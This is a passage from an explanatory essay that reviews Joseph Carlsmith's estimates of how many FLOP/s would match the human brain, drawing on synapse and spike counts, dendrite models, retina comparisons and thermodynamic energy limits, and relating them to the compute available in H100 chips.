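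The 6502 processor, for example, originally ran at about a million ticks per second. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of it reached about 1,000 ticks per second on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated tick took about a million real ones. An ordinary emulator avoids most of this work by reproducing what the processor does to stored information and ignoring the electronics.

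People can write such an emulator because they know what the processor is for. Finding that out from the parts alone is much harder. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, in which they could observe and change anything. According to Carlsmith, they found interesting patterns but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. So better recordings of the brain may not be enough to show which parts an estimate should count.

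Counting can also produce an estimate that is too low. A V100 can exchange about 3 × 10^11 bytes per second with other chips. Someone who saw only this traffic and assumed one FLOP per byte would estimate 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 300 times too low, because they would miss the arithmetic inside the chip. Counting only the spikes that pass between neurons would likewise give too low an estimate if neurons do a lot of complicated processing internally. A model that leaves out something essential will fail at the brain's tasks however fast it runs, and its FLOP/s is no guide to what a successful model would need.

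Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, but the experts he consulted started from different assumptions. Some started with simple models that had already had some success and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the biology and asked for evidence that any of it could safely be left out. Neuroscientists cannot yet provide either kind of evidence, so an expert's estimate depends heavily on which assumption they start with.

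## Counting spikes and synapses

Carlsmith's main estimate counts the signals that pass between cells. What happens inside a neuron can affect what a person says or does only by changing the signals the neuron sends. A model that turned incoming signals into the right outgoing ones could therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. On this basis, he estimates the computation needed to model each spike's effect on the receiving neuron, that neuron's "firing decision" (whether it fires a spike of its own), and learning. He also asks whether the brain's other signals would add much to the total.

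### How often spikes arrive

The number of spikes through synapses per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. Neither figure is known well. Synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death, so the usual estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 is rough.

Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but recordings from living animals suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second. Even that range may be too high, because the usual recording methods tend to pick out the most active cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

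The brain's energy supply provides a check that doesn't depend on which cells researchers happen to record. Each spike lets charged particles through the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, estimated how many spikes the energy used by the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could pay for. He arrived at an average of 0.16 per neuron per second, or 0.94 if he chose every assumption so as to understate the cost of a spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body does. Carlsmith gives most weight to this kind of evidence and uses a range of 0.1 to 1:

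*10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second*

Many older estimates came out higher because they assumed about 100 spikes per second. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike, and gave the result as 10^17 operations per second. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation gives roughly 10^14 to 10^15. Using those rates also lowers Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16, which assumed 200 calculations per second at each connection, to between 10^13 and 10^14. Carlsmith found that estimates of this type differ mainly in the synapse count and the firing rate, and hardly at all in method. An error in the method would therefore affect all of them, so their similar results are weak evidence that any of them is right.

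### The cost of one spike

The simplest model of a spike's effect takes one FLOP. A spike either arrives or it doesn't, so the program only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The addition doesn't need to be very precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, while another suggested that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be adequate. An H100 runs twice as fast at that precision as it does in the comparison of one chip with one brain.

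Real synapses are more complicated. When a spike arrives, the chance that a given release site lets out its chemicals can be below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. Carlsmith doubts that modelling this randomness takes much computation, since a computer can easily draw random numbers, and many neural network models leave it out. But Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, thought it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complex ways.

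The effect of a spike also takes time to build up and fade, as channels in the receiving membrane open and close. If two spikes arrive close enough together, their effects overlap and may push the neuron over its threshold. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, treated this changing response as central to what a synapse does. In a 2010 book he counted 40 FLOP per spike for the response, at least 1 for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes per second, he estimated a lower bound of about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But his firing rate is several times higher than Lennie's energy budget allows. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same count per spike gives about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

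Carlsmith takes 100 FLOP per spike as his upper figure, enough to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 with room for things he may have missed:

*10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s*

The ends of this range differ by a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 coming from the number of spikes and another 100 from the computation needed for each spike. Better measurements of synapses and firing rates could narrow the range for the number of spikes. The computation per spike depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour matters for the brain's tasks, which measurement alone won't settle.

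### Deciding when to fire

Firing decisions can matter to an estimate of the brain's computation, even though the brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A simulation usually has to update each neuron many times per second, whether or not it fires. If it updates each neuron 1,000 times per second, and neurons spike once per second or less on average, the number of updates makes up for the smaller number of neurons.

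Neuroscientists' models of these updates vary widely in complexity. The simplest unit in Carlsmith's comparison, like many artificial neurons, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses several equations to describe how different ions flow through the membrane. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, designed a two-equation model that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as firing quickly when a stimulus begins and then slowing down. He also estimated how much computation his own model and the Hodgkin-Huxley model require.

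| Model of the neuron | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

Simulating neurons may take less compute if they don't need such frequent updates. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and work out all its spikes at once. Sarpeshkar's estimate includes compute for a firing decision only when the neuron fires. But some simulations of simple neurons need steps as short as a thousandth of a millisecond to reproduce how large networks synchronise.

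Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, and uses the computation it requires as the top of his range for firing decisions. Simpler models have predicted spikes quite well in some experiments. One predicted 96 per cent of a more detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Others predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in laboratory dishes.

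These tests were simpler than what a neuron normally does. In many of them, experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Nobody can yet record or control all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain. It is also unclear how accurate a prediction has to be. Carlsmith draws an analogy with a conversation, where someone could predict the volume, common sounds and turn-taking quite well without producing a meaningful sentence.

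### Learning and other signals

People need little learning to do a familiar task such as tying a shoelace, but they can also learn new tasks, so an estimate of the brain's computation has to cover learning too. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation various learning methods would need.

A Hebbian rule strengthens or weakens a synapse depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and sometimes on a reward signal. Each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, adds a backward pass that roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network forwards. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain could do anything similar. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives every synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not quickly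 overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that it needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one number per synapse.

Some kinds of learning are too slow to affect the total much. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit) disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even if modelling each such event took a million FLOP, this would add little to the compute needed for 10^14 spikes through synapses every second. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning as well, which leaves his range at 10^13 to 10^17. Adding separate compute for synapses, firing decisions and learning would triple both ends, but he considers the figures too rough for a factor of three to matter.

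He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist he interviewed, suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so a program that had to track each channel could need much more computation.

The brain also signals in ways other than sending spikes through synapses. Carlsmith accepts that several of these matter for behaviour but doubts that they would add much to the FLOP/s estimate.

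- **Neuromodulators** are chemicals that change the activity of whole groups of neurons. Many spread by diffusion, which is slow, and neurons release some of them rarely. A cell may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a larger molecule of this kind.
- **Glia** are the brain's other cells, which support neurons but may also process information. Zebrafish glia, for example, register that the fish's actions are having no effect and cause it to change its behaviour. The brain has about as many glia as neurons, so if each cost as much to model as a neuron, the total would less than double. By one estimate neurons use 96 per cent of the energy in the brain's grey matter, which also suggests that they do most of the work.
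- **Electrical synapses** let current flow directly from one cell to another. They are fast but much rarer than chemical synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, the computer scientist expected them to be easy to model because their effect is roughly proportional to the signal and involves no delay.

The case for leaving out electrical synapses is weaker than it looks, because they pass current continuously and a model may have to update them at every time-step. If chemical synapses need an update only when a spike arrives, about once per second, and electrical ones need 1,000 updates per second, then electrical synapses would have to be more than 1,000 times rarer to take less computation. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts seem to treat their role as minor.

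### Steps instead of spikes

The same issue affects the whole estimate. Counting only spikes assumes that a synapse costs nothing while no spike is arriving. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need far more:

*10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second × 1 FLOP = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s*

The lowest figure on this basis equals the highest in Carlsmith's range. Several of the experts he consulted count this way by default, and so did Sandberg and Bostrom in their estimates for brain emulation. But a large cortical simulation in 2009 updated its neurons at every step and its synapses only when a spike arrived. If a synapse's weight stays the same between spikes, it needs no calculation until the next one arrives.

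Idle synapses may still use computation on real chips. Artificial networks often contain many zeros, and ordinary hardware multiplies by them anyway. Carlsmith treats this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain, which is reasonable for his question, but the overhang argument is about existing chips. If a program on those chips had to process every synapse every millisecond, one brain would take 100 to 1,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 would then run 15,000 to 150,000 brains.

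Some parts of the brain work on even finer timescales. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to differences of less than 10 microseconds between the times a sound reaches each ear. If the whole brain needed such precision, a simulation would take 100 times as many steps as one that updates every millisecond. Carlsmith thinks these cases may be too rare to change the total much, or may depend on combining many less precise signals.

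### One neuron as a deep network

The strongest evidence for a much higher estimate comes from dendrites. In the simplest models, dendrites only carry signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Real dendrites can also produce spikes, and the effect of one input can depend on which others arrive nearby. A single artificial threshold unit can't compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review article, describes experiments suggesting that calcium channels allow some dendrites to compute it.

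Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured this complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate one neuron. Their target was a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, with a realistic three-dimensional shape and 12 types of ion channel in each section of dendrite. They fed the model random spikes at synapses all over its dendrites and recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond. Then they trained networks to predict both from the same inputs.

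As a trial run, Beniaguev and colleagues used a neural network to imitate a simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. One hidden unit was enough. For the detailed neuron, ordinary fully connected networks failed, and they got a good fit only with a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same set of filters to a moving window of recent inputs. This network had seven layers with 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and scored 0.9911 for predicting spikes. That score is the chance that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

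Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. These are channels at the synapse that open fully only if the surrounding membrane is already active, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours. They also stay open for tens of milliseconds. When the researchers removed them from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units fitted it just as well. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the complete neuron requires a network of five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by the researchers' institute, ELSC, equates one real neuron with about 600 to 900 artificial ones.

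Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, as much as 2 million H100s provide. The chips delivered by late 2025 would then be enough for only seven or eight brains, leaving almost no overhang.

Others had reached similar totals by different routes. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher writing on his blog, objected that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on outdated neuroscience. The brain's connections had been found to process information themselves, which he argued raises its computational complexity "by several orders of magnitude". According to Carlsmith, Dettmers's total was about 10^21 FLOP/s. Kurzweil had also allowed for complex dendrites in a 2005 book, budgeting 1,000 calculations for each spike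 through a synapse, which gave him an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second.

### Smaller networks for the same neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. They had tried only two kinds of network, expected that others would be smaller, and released their data so that people could look for smaller ones. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their results hardly improved beyond four layers. Dropping the other three of the network's seven layers would save less arithmetic than their number suggests, though, because by Carlsmith's count the first layer does more than half of the total.

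A different design saved far more, predicting spikes to the same standard with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, instead of about 10 million. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes this network, which imitates the same model neuron but keeps a running memory, so it doesn't have to re-examine a long window of past inputs at every step. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades within milliseconds. A small network with one hidden layer uses these traces and the current values of about 20 memory units to update those units, each of which fades at its own rate. The output is a weighted sum of the memory units.

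Spieler and colleagues then shrank the model further, to 8,104 parameters, by adding up neighbouring inputs along each branch of the dendrite before combining the branches. The table extends Carlsmith's calculation to these models, assuming that each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. The LSTM is an older type of network with memory that the researchers used for comparison.

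| Model of the neuron | Parameters | Score for predicting spikes | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Memory units with branches | 8,104 | Above 0.991 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Memory units, no branches | 53,000 | About 0.991 | 10^19 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | About 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |

The best design lowers the estimate about a thousandfold, so the figure of 10^21 was mostly due to an unsuitable network, but the new estimate is still above 10^15. The integrate-and-fire model fits much worse than the others, and even the accurate model that needs the least compute is about 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

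Most of what remains comes from counting steps instead of spikes. Counted that way, even the integrate-and-fire model needs 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and adding realistic dendrites raises that figure only about sixfold. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had given Carlsmith a reason to expect a modest increase. Dendrites form a branching tree, and much of what they do amounts to adding up the inputs on a branch and then transforming the sum non-linearly, so that the output isn't simply proportional to it.

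Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOP and one non-linear step takes perhaps 10, so the total is 1,010. If the inputs are split among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree can't have more of these steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The two versions of the memory model are consistent with this. The version that follows the tree needs about six times as much computation as the integrate-and-fire model, while the version without branches, which lets any input interact with any other, needs about 40 times as much.

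This limit applies only if the simple model also updates all its inputs at every step. Running 100 or 1,000 non-linear steps per neuron every millisecond could still require 100 or 1,000 times as much compute as an estimate that counts only spikes. At least one expert Carlsmith consulted did not accept the tree argument at all.

Later work on human cells suggests higher estimates. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares human and rat neurons from the upper layers of the cortex, using networks like Beniaguev's. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron. Human neurons have larger and more complex dendrites, and their NMDA receptors respond more sharply to voltage. The comparison does not show how much larger a compact model like Spieler's would have to be for a human cell. Even if it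 were ten times larger, the resulting estimate would be around 2 × 10^19, a hundredth of the figure from the seven-layer network.

### Whether a neuron's exact output matters

All these networks try to reproduce a neuron's output to the millisecond. If the brain's tasks depend only on how often neurons fire, much less accuracy is enough. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the average firing rate of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron with a two-layer network, whose hidden layer represents the dendrites and whose output represents the cell body. It explained 94 per cent of the variation, against 82 per cent for a one-layer network. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* applies the same approach to the firing rates of basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron.

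Spike timing clearly matters in some places, such as the owl's hearing system. But when researchers added a single spike to a large simulated network, the firing pattern across the whole network changed completely within half a second. Real brains function despite a lot of random variation in their spikes, so most of what they do probably doesn't depend on the exact time of each one. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

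Imitating something accurately also doesn't necessarily show how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do everything a supercomputer can. Spieler and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, noting that no neuron has to imitate another neuron.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct experiment, which was to train a single cortical neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out something important. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

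### Reasons the range may be too high

Carlsmith's method models every neuron separately, but the brain may use many neurons to represent one quantity, because single neurons are noisy and averaging over a group is more reliable. Computers don't have this noise, so a program might store the quantity once. One study that Carlsmith cites found that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, which means that roughly ten numbers can describe what the whole group is doing at any moment.

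If ten numbers could stand in for thousands of neurons, the estimate might fall by a factor of 100 or more. Carlsmith says this possibility would be at the top of his list for further investigation. The finding does not establish that they can, however. Ten numbers may describe the state of a network, but working out how they change could still take a lot of computation. Laboratory animals also perform very simple tasks, and harder ones might use more of the network's range.

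The cerebellum contains about 69 billion neurons, around 80 per cent of the brain's total. A few people are born without one, and some reports say that their intelligence is only mildly affected. Leaving it out would lower the estimate by less than its share of neurons, because it uses less than 10 per cent of the brain's energy and may have a similarly small share of the synapses. Carlsmith includes it because a brain estimate has to cover every task, and people without a cerebellum often have trouble controlling their movements. This reason is weaker for an AI system that only reads and writes.

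### What neuroscientists think

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information-processing. Eric Jonas had tried to analyse a simple processor and found that standard methods revealed little. He thought modelling dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as simply adding up a neuron's inputs. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm *C. elegans*, advised planning for the highest plausible figure while so much remains unknown.

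Carlsmith interviewed people who were willing to discuss the question, and found many of them through other interviewees or professional connections, so the interviews are not a survey of the field. He thinks this selection probably favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Many of the experts admitted that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling, the tradition someone trained in, or the wish for their own research to be important.

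The range also depends heavily on judgement. Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and then checked whether 10 to 100 times as much would cover the complications he knew of. Although his figures for synapses, firing decisions and learning agree, they are therefore not independent estimates. They could also be too low together, because if synapses do complex calculations that no program can simplify, dendrites probably do too.

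## Estimates from the retina, energy and communication

Counting spikes and synapses doesn't show how much of a neuron's behaviour a program has to copy, so some researchers have looked for estimates that don't depend on this. They have scaled up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already do, calculated a limit from the brain's energy supply, and compared how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith used these methods to check his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

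### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. It processes the image itself and sends the results to the brain through about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Moravec had worked on robot vision, where detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. He assigned one patch to each fibre of the optic nerve and allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell individual images apart when they arrive faster than that:

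*10^6 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations per second*

He then multiplied by 100,000, roughly the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's, to get 10^14 for the whole brain. That ratio is uncertain, because Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which would reduce the total to about 4 × 10^12.

The calculation also leaves out much of what the retina does, such as adapting to changing light, anticipating where a moving object will be, responding when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppressing vision during rapid eye movements. Neuroscientists have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells as a retina views natural scenes, and Carlsmith worked out how much computation two of these networks need. A network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells in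 2019 needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell if it predicts 2,500 cells at once. If it predicted only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, it would need about 200 times more per cell. A network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017 needs about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell. At 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, a million cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

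Scaling from the retina to the brain adds uncertainty. The brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina and has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the ratio used, Moravec's figure for the retina becomes 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the figures from the two networks become 10^16 to 10^20. Moravec preferred to scale by weight and volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures, and preferred to scale by number of neurons.

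Most of the gap between Moravec's figure and the newer ones probably comes from the difference in tasks. A network that predicts every spike of a cell may need far more computation than a program that only finds edges, just as imitating a neuron to the millisecond may take more than performing its function. Carlsmith also noticed that an image-recognition network can run on about as much computation as the salamander network, although it processes much larger colour images and identifies what is in them. He therefore suspects that the retina networks are much larger than they need to be.

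Even an accurate estimate for the retina might not apply to the rest of the brain. The retina changes less with experience than the cortex, and its signals mostly flow in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. Moravec argued that these differences need not raise the estimate, because vision is so important for survival that evolution may have given the retina more computation than average brain tissue. The specialists Carlsmith interviewed were open to the method. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Markus Meister was sympathetic to using it to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain, and Stephen Baccus answered "maybe" when asked whether neurons in the cortex take about as much computation to model as those in the retina.

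### Programs that do part of the brain's work

Networks that classify photographs allow a similar comparison with the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, which sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses include the correct label 95 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

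Getting from there to the whole brain requires two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity used to recognise images. The other is how much larger the network would have to be to match people at the task in all conditions, since such networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Carlsmith tried three combinations of these numbers.

| Case | Share of the brain used | Network enlarged by | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
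|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He describes these inputs as "very made-up". Some evidence suggests that the network and the visual cortex do related work. In monkeys, a model built on an image classifier explained about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. But the images shown to the monkeys explained more than 15 per cent of the total variation in only about half of the 307 neurons recorded. In mice, neurons in the same area also respond to the animal's own movements. Much of what the visual cortex does therefore isn't image classification, and Carlsmith questions whether it makes sense to assign a percentage to the part that is.

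Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI, made the same kind of comparison for language in 2019. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 could transcribe speech at least as accurately as humans using about 10^9 FLOP/s. If transcribing speech takes at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain's capacity is at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system used about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler assumed that this was equivalent to 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

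All these estimates divide a program's computation by a small fraction that nobody has measured. If the true fraction is a hundredth of the assumed one, the estimate is 100 times too low. The resources a brain uses for a task also don't always reflect how much computation the task needs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a huge number of spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Recognising objects is a fairer test because evolution is likely to have made the brain efficient at it. But a person looking at a photograph also judges distances, notices danger and remembers similar places, and a program can match the person's score without doing any of these.

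Carlsmith takes the image comparison as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low. To get an estimate well above 10^17, one would have to assume that a network that could replace 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex needs about a thousand times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a limit that doesn't require knowing what any part of the brain does. A computer loses information whenever the inputs to a step can't be reconstructed from the result. For example, 58 plus 23 is 81, but 81 alone isn't enough to work out which two numbers were added. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that information can't be erased without using energy. Erasure reduces the number of states the computer could be in. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the number of possible states of the surroundings has to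 grow, which means the computer has to give off heat.

According to Landauer's principle, the minimum for one bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin and uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

*1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit*

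*20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second*

A cold room does not raise this limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, explained that the relevant temperature is that of the skull and blood, because the brain has to get rid of its entropy through them. Perhaps 40 per cent of the 20 watts goes into maintaining cells, but subtracting that would lower the limit by less than half.

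Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22, which some people round to 2 × 10^22. Sandberg also started from 20 watts but divided by 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value at body temperature. He probably multiplied *kT* by the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which would give 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The lower figure of 7 × 10^21 is correct.

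#### From erased bits to FLOP

This limit applies to erasures, so converting it into a limit on FLOP/s requires a further assumption. If the brain worked like an ordinary computer, combining two 8-bit numbers into one would erase at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Existing digital circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. An efficient design for multiplying 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 operations per second.

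But the brain may not work like an ordinary computer, and computation doesn't have to erase information. For example, a machine that adds two numbers and keeps one of them can recover the other from the sum. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) describes research on "reversible" computers, which would use such operations to avoid the energy use that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. In principle, any computation can run this way with modest extra time and memory. A brain that did so could erase very few bits while doing work that takes a great many FLOP to reproduce.

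The limit of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s assumes that a program needs at most one FLOP for every bit that the brain has enough energy to erase. Riedel thought it very unlikely that a program would need more, partly because brains have to discard a lot of information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain may only need to work out from them whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

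A better reason is that the brain's parts use far more energy than the minimum. Sandberg reports a rough energy budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, in which each synaptic transmission uses 10^-14 joules, more than 3 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. Even if modelling the transmission took 100 FLOP, the brain would be using over 30,000 times the minimum per FLOP. Nearly reversible hardware would also have to be extraordinarily precise, whereas the brain is warm and noisy, and relies on chemicals diffusing across gaps. However, Frank thought it possible that some processes in the brain are close to reversible and play a part in computation.

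As Carlsmith points out, this reasoning hardly uses Landauer's principle. It compares the energy the brain spends on an operation with the FLOP needed to reproduce it, which works with any unit of energy. Brain cells get most of their energy from ATP molecules, each of which releases about 10^-19 joules, so the brain can use at most 2 × 10^20 of them per second. If a useful operation takes at least one ATP molecule, and one FLOP can reproduce it, 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s is enough. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten molecules to do as much as one FLOP, which lowers the figure to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

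A calculation in *Energetics of the brain and AI* shows why the argument from energy use is safer than the argument from erasures. In one simple model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information per spike. With 10^11 neurons each firing once per second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second. If it erased nothing else, a program running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do 10,000 FLOP for each bit the brain erased, and the assumption of one FLOP per erasure would be badly wrong. The limit of 7 × 10^21 would still hold, but only because the brain uses far more energy per bit than it has to.

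The physicist David Wolpert was more doubtful about such calculations. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he described scientists as "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works. He also expected Landauer's principle to lead to large overestimates, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass on a single bit.

Later writers have disputed how close the brain comes to the physical limits. *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay by Jacob Cannell, argues that a bound should include the energy used by wiring, since brains and chips consist mostly of connections and an ordinary wire or axon dissipates energy along its whole length as a signal passes. A reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, rejects that analysis. The dispute affects estimates of how much more efficient computers could become, but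 neither position supports a figure near 7 × 10^21. If wiring uses most of the energy, little is left for calculation, and if the brain is inefficient, it does far fewer operations than physics allows.

#### What energy can show

Energy can also give an estimate instead of a limit. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a spike uses to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, about 5 × 10^-15 joules. This gave 2 × 10^15 jumps per second, which he thought roughly equal to the number of synaptic operations per second. His final range was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

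Reversing the calculation is much less informative. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the processing and storage capacity of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption. Sandberg calculated that this would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second at the average efficiency of computers at the time, more than most estimates for the brain. He objected that anyone who first assumes a number of operations can get any energy figure they want. Sandberg also expected the energy needs of AI built from scratch to have little to do with those of the brain, because such a system might work directly with higher-level concepts instead of simulating billions of neural firings.

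The energy limit is too high to settle much about the overhang argument. At 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s per brain, the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025 would be enough for two brains. The limit doesn't exclude 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure from modelling every neuron as a seven-layer network. It does count against the idea that doing what the brain does requires as much compute as the largest emulation figures, such as 10^25 FLOP/s for tracking chemical concentrations.

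### How fast information moves

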